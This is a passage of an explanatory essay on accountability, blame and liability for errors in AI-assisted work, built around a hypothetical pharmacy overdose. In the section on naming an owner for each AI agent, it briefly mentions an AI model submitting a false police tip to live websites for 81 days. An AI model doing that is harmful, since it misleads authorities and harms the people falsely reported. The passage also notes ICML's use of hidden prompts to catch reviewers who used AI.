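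Leveson says that blame "is a matter for courts", partly because people hide information from investigators who are looking for a culprit. CAST also assumes that almost nobody knowingly causes an accident. That assumption helps investigators find causes, but it makes a CAST report a poor basis for deciding who deserves punishment.

### Judging without the benefit of hindsight

Anyone who judges the pharmacist already knows that the dose was wrong. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe two effects of this knowledge. Outcome bias leads people to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. In a study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthesiologists rated care as substandard when the patient had a bad outcome, but identical care as acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Hindsight bias leads people to overestimate how predictable an event was and how much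 they would have known beforehand. Both effects persist even when researchers warn people about them.

Woods and Cook identify three mistakes that reviewers make as a result, all of which could affect the clinic inquiry. Reviewers assume that people will remember a fact whenever it matters, so they would expect a pharmacist who knows about pounds and kilograms to have thought of them. They also assume that anything on a screen was noticeable, including the weight of 154 kilograms. Finally, they assume that the goal that turned out to matter most was obviously the most important at the time, although the pharmacist also had 140 drafts to finish.

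Experiments that recreate a decision can mislead investigators if they leave out the time people needed to make it. In 2009, an airliner lost thrust in both engines over New York, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* reports that simulated flights back to the airport succeeded until investigators added a realistic 35-second delay for the crew to decide what to do, after which the simulated plane crashed.

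Warning reviewers about the bias that comes from knowing the outcome doesn't remove it, so a hospital should hide the outcome from those who judge the pharmacist's check. It could mix the draft into a batch of ordinary ones and give the reviewers the same screen and three minutes that the pharmacist had.

### Making people answer

On Kiener's theory, the hospital owes the patient an explanation even if no one was careless. To decide whether someone also deserves blame or discipline, many safety managers use the *substitution test*, which the psychologist James Reason popularized in the 1990s. They imagine a colleague with similar training in the person's place, with the same information and working conditions. If the colleague would probably have done the same, punishing the person is unfair, and replacing them wouldn't make the work safer.

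A hospital can run this test with real colleagues. If eight out of ten pharmacists approve the wrong draft under the original conditions, the pharmacist in the clinic did what most would have done. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. Even if one pharmacist in five would notice the error, there is an 11 per cent chance that all ten in the sample would miss it. If only two in ten approve the draft, that doesn't prove negligence, since a careful person can sometimes miss an error that most colleagues would catch.

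The substitution test also has a more serious weakness, because a whole group can have bad habits. If every pharmacist on the ward has stopped reading the weight, they would all pass. American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In a 1932 case, the owners of two tugboats had to pay for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few other owners supplied them. The test is therefore a good way to show that a failure wasn't peculiar to one person, but it can't show that the usual way of working was good enough.

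The test is fair only if the investigator applies it to everyone involved. Applying it only to the pharmacist may excuse the pharmacist and leave the managers unexamined. The investigator should also ask whether other managers with the same information would have set a three-minute quota, or bought a dosing system without asking who checked the weights.

### What a just culture owes the victim

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argues for a *just culture*, in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment but still answer for what they did. In *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (2002), he contrasts an older view that human error causes accidents with a newer view that it is a symptom of deeper problems. Most organisations that adopt a just culture try to draw a line between honest mistakes and unacceptable conduct. In his later book on just culture, Dekker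 argues that who draws the line matters more than where it falls, since a manager who decides whether a pharmacist was reckless may also have set the pharmacist's quota.

Dekker prefers a restorative approach, which begins with who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. In the clinic, the patient needs treatment, an honest account and perhaps an apology. The pharmacist may also need support after harming someone by accident. The hospital is in the best position to provide all of this.

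A critic can reply that victims are owed more than better procedures, which protect future patients but do nothing for someone who has already had an overdose. The restorative approach partly answers this because it starts with the victim's needs, but it is less convincing when the victim wants someone punished and someone deserves it. If a manager had read reports of wrong weights and hidden them to protect the quota, offering the family an explanation and a new procedure would treat a serious wrong as a misunderstanding.

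Staff speak more freely if their statements are confidential and can't be used against them, but a family may need those statements to find out what happened. Aviation's reporting system partly addresses this conflict by not protecting reports of accidents and crimes. A hospital could keep its staff's interviews confidential but give the family the logs, the screens, the quota and the inquiry's findings. Someone outside the hospital should decide whether anyone was seriously at fault, because the hospital has an interest in the answer.

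### Paying for the harm

Compensation rules can be more generous to victims than rules for blame, because a company can pay without anyone thinking worse of it. The main compensation rules differ in what the patient has to prove.

| Rule | What the victim must show | Who pays | Main drawback for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | The careless party or its employer | The defendant holds much of the evidence, and a careful defendant owes nothing |
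| Strict liability for products | A defective product caused the harm | The manufacturer, even if it took every care | A sound product used in a badly organised workplace gives no claim |
| Relative fault | The parties were at fault, and by how much | Each party in proportion to its fault | If one party can't pay, the victim may lose its share |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability to AI by treating software as a product and an AI developer as a manufacturer. It applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) also lists duties to disclose evidence and presumptions of defect among the changes. These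 help victims who can't work out from the outside why a program failed.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. It cites the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses of their own AI agents.

In the clinic, the patient would have to argue that a dosing system is defective if it accepts any weight in the record without comparing it with earlier ones. This is plausible because confusion between pounds and kilograms is common and the comparison is easy to make. But the directive doesn't make a hospital strictly liable for setting a bad quota, so the patient would need a fault-based claim for that. The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but the EU withdrew it.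 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring back AI liability rules.

Safety rules can also help victims indirectly, because fault is easier to prove when the law specifies what a careful organisation must do. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed that duty without changing it. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that systems in the Act's eight listed categories now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. High-risk AI built into other regulated products has until August 2028. Until the duty applies, someone harmed by a system with poor oversight can't cite a breach of it and will have to rely on general standards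 of care.

Colorado's 2026 law, SB 26-189, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in lawsuits over unlawful discrimination in such decisions. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The law doesn't create any new joint and several liability. It also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for another's discriminatory acts.

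That last rule matters because a large vendor could otherwise make every hospital that buys its system agree to pay for the vendor's mistakes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the law applies to health care organisations, but it would not cover the clinic's overdose unless the error involved discrimination. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* says this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay it. According to Davis Polk, the new law drops the duty of reasonable care that its predecessor would have imposed.

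Suppose the clinic's patient lost $100,000, and a jury puts 70 per cent of the fault on the hospital and 30 per cent on the vendor, which has gone bankrupt. If each pays only its own share, the patient receives $70,000. Under strict product liability, the vendor would owe all $100,000 but couldn't pay it. Joint and several liability would serve the patient best here, because the hospital would have to cover the vendor's share. None of these rules covers harm when no product was defective and nobody was careless. New Zealand covers many such cases through a public scheme that pays for injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault.

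### A named owner for every AI agent

One proposal for making accountability clearer is to give every AI agent a named human owner. A victim would know whom to ask, and a company couldn't leave an agent running after the team that built it had moved on. If someone at Anthropic had been responsible for checking what the model submitted to live websites, they might have noticed the false police tip before 81 days had passed.

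But naming someone as an agent's owner doesn't give them control over it. Suppose an owner has 40 agents and each takes 200 actions a day. Reviewing a day's 8,000 actions at ten seconds each would take more than 22 hours. If an agent causes harm, everyone will know whom to blame, although the owner had no realistic chance to stop it. The company would have chosen the owner in advance as its moral crumple zone. The owner might also be a junior employee. Medsker and Virmani point out that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on poorly visible human work, including that of junior operators on short-term contracts.

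The precautions that Baum and colleagues recommend would give an owner a more realistic job. Besides limiting the agent beforehand and reviewing its work afterwards, the owner would decide when the agent must hand a problem to a person, and would revise the rules after each review. This resembles how a manager delegates to an employee, except that a manager can ask whether the employee understands why a rule matters and rely on the answer. The owner of an AI agent has less reason to trust its answer, and so has to write down far more of what they expect.

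Baum and colleagues also identify several ways this process can fail. The owner may write bad rules, the agent may receive a faulty version of them or fail to follow them, or the owner may never inspect the results. If the owner wrote sensible rules and the agent ignored them, the developer would have more to explain than the owner.

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models divides responsibility for serious risks among several people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that developers must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A hospital could divide responsibility for its dosing system in the same way. The named owner should be senior enough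 to change the quota or switch the system off, and somebody else should check the owner's work.

### Judgements that a person must be able to defend

*When No One Owns the Judgment* proposes tying accountability to particular judgements rather than to an agent or the use of AI. An institution would identify the decisions for which a person must understand the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take charge of correcting mistakes. For example, a scientist reviewing a paper could use AI to polish the wording, but would have to be able to defend each criticism.

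The paper uses the ICML machine-learning conference to show why a rule about AI use isn't enough. In 2026, ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. It used hidden prompts to catch people who broke the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions connected with the offending reviews. The prompts identified reviewers who had used AI, but couldn't show whether they understood and agreed with what they had submitted.

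The proposal works well in the clinic case because it reveals a gap that a named owner might overlook. The pharmacist could defend the judgement that 154 milligrams is the right dose for someone who weighs 154 kilograms. But the dose also depended on the patient weighing 154 kilograms, and nobody was responsible for defending that judgement. The hospital would have found this gap if it had listed both judgements before introducing the system.

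The hospital could get this wrong by adding a box for the pharmacist to tick to confirm that the weight was correct. The judgement would then have an owner on paper, but the pharmacist still couldn't see the patient, so the box would only shift blame. The hospital has to give people the means to check a judgement before asking them to own it. It could then pick a few approvals at random each week and ask the pharmacist to explain them, which would show whether people can defend their decisions. The paper gives two illustrative cases but doesn't test its proposal.

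People may hide their use of AI, which is a problem for any system of accountability. In a study of Chinese newsrooms, journalists used AI widely but were reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might think them lazy or careless. An investigator can't trace an error through a tool that nobody admits to using, so employers need to let staff disclose their AI use without automatically losing credit.

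### What the records must contain

Each of these methods depends on knowing what happened, and an ordinary log of messages and approvals leaves out much of that. A provenance record that could support all of them would need to include:

- who or what proposed, approved, changed or corrected each step, with the version of any AI model;
- the source of each input, including who entered a weight and in which unit;
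- what each person's screen showed when they made a decision, and what it left out;
- when each person opened and finished a task, and whether they had a practical way to refuse it;
- the working conditions, such as quotas, staffing and permissions, with who set them and when;
- warnings, complaints and errors that people caught, and who received the reports.

Most logs mainly record the first item, so they tend to make the last person who clicked look responsible. The record of working conditions is just as important. Without it, an investigator could show that the pharmacist spent only three minutes on the draft, but not that the quota required that pace.

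A complete record can show that the pharmacist approved a dose, but not whether the pharmacist understood or agreed with it, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* points out. Detailed records also make it easy to spy on staff. A pharmacist who knows that managers track reading times may leave each draft open for longer without reading it more carefully. The hospital should therefore limit who can see individual timings and use them only to investigate a failure. It also shouldn't have sole control of the record. If a patient needs the record to prove a claim, an independent body should be able to obtain it, and a court should be able to count missing entries against the organisation that was supposed to keep them.

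### The clinic case resolved

Such a record makes it possible to settle what the vendor, the hospital, the pharmacist and the nurse each owe. The table applies if the overdose injured the patient and the facts are as described at the start. The clinic records weights in pounds, so it is probably in the United States, where the EU directive wouldn't apply, but the table shows what a similar strict rule would mean for the vendor.

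| Purpose | Party | Verdict | Added fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Vendor | Make the system flag weights that differ sharply from earlier ones | The record contains no earlier weights, so a bedside scale is needed instead |
| Learning | Hospital | Show the weight to someone who can see the patient, and allow time to question it | In trials, pharmacists with more time miss just as many wrong weights, so lengthening the check won't help |
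| Learning | Pharmacist | Provide a second source for the weight | The screen did show an earlier weight of 70 kilograms, so investigators must find out why it was easy to miss |
| Learning | Nurse | Add the recorded weight to the nurse's screen | The weight was already there, so the nurse needs a prompt to compare it with the patient |
| Answering | Vendor | Explain what the system checks; no blame if it had made this clear | It had told the hospital that the system verified weights |
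| Answering | Hospital | Explain, apologise and accept blame for leaving the weights unchecked | It had asked who checked them and received a false assurance |
| Answering | Pharmacist | Give an honest account; no blame | The pharmacist was reading football scores, or noticed the odd weight and approved the dose anyway |
| Answering | Nurse | Give an honest account; no blame | The nurse suspected that the dose was too high and gave it without asking |
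| Paying | Vendor | Pay under a strict rule if the missing comparison makes the product defective | The vendor had supplied a weight warning and the hospital had switched it off |
| Paying | Hospital | Pay for its own negligence in arranging the work | It had arranged a reasonable check of weights, which failed through nobody's fault |
| Paying | Pharmacist | Pay nothing | The pharmacist was negligent, in which case the hospital would normally pay as employer |
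| Paying | Nurse | Pay nothing | The nurse was negligent and worked for an agency, which might then have to pay |

The hospital is more to blame for the unchecked weights than for the quota. With only the recorded weight on the screen, a pharmacist could not have found the error by studying the draft, however long they spent on it. The quota matters because it discouraged calling the ward, the one step that would have helped. The managers would be more clearly at fault for the quota as well if the log showed that pharmacists on quieter shifts regularly phoned about unusual weights. But if pharmacists never phoned, even when they had time, the quota would probably have made no difference to this patient.

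The vendor's share of the responsibility is the least certain. An engineer might reasonably say that the system only has to calculate doses and that the hospital is responsible for accurate records. But the vendor knew that its system would take weights straight from those records, and hospitals had reported confusion between pounds and kilograms for years. The vendor's responsibility depends largely on what it said about the product. If the manual told hospitals to confirm every weight at the bedside, a hospital that ignored it would bear most of the blame. That instruction might not protect the vendor from a strict liability claim, because a warning in a manual is a poor substitute for a comparison that the software could have made in a fraction of a second.
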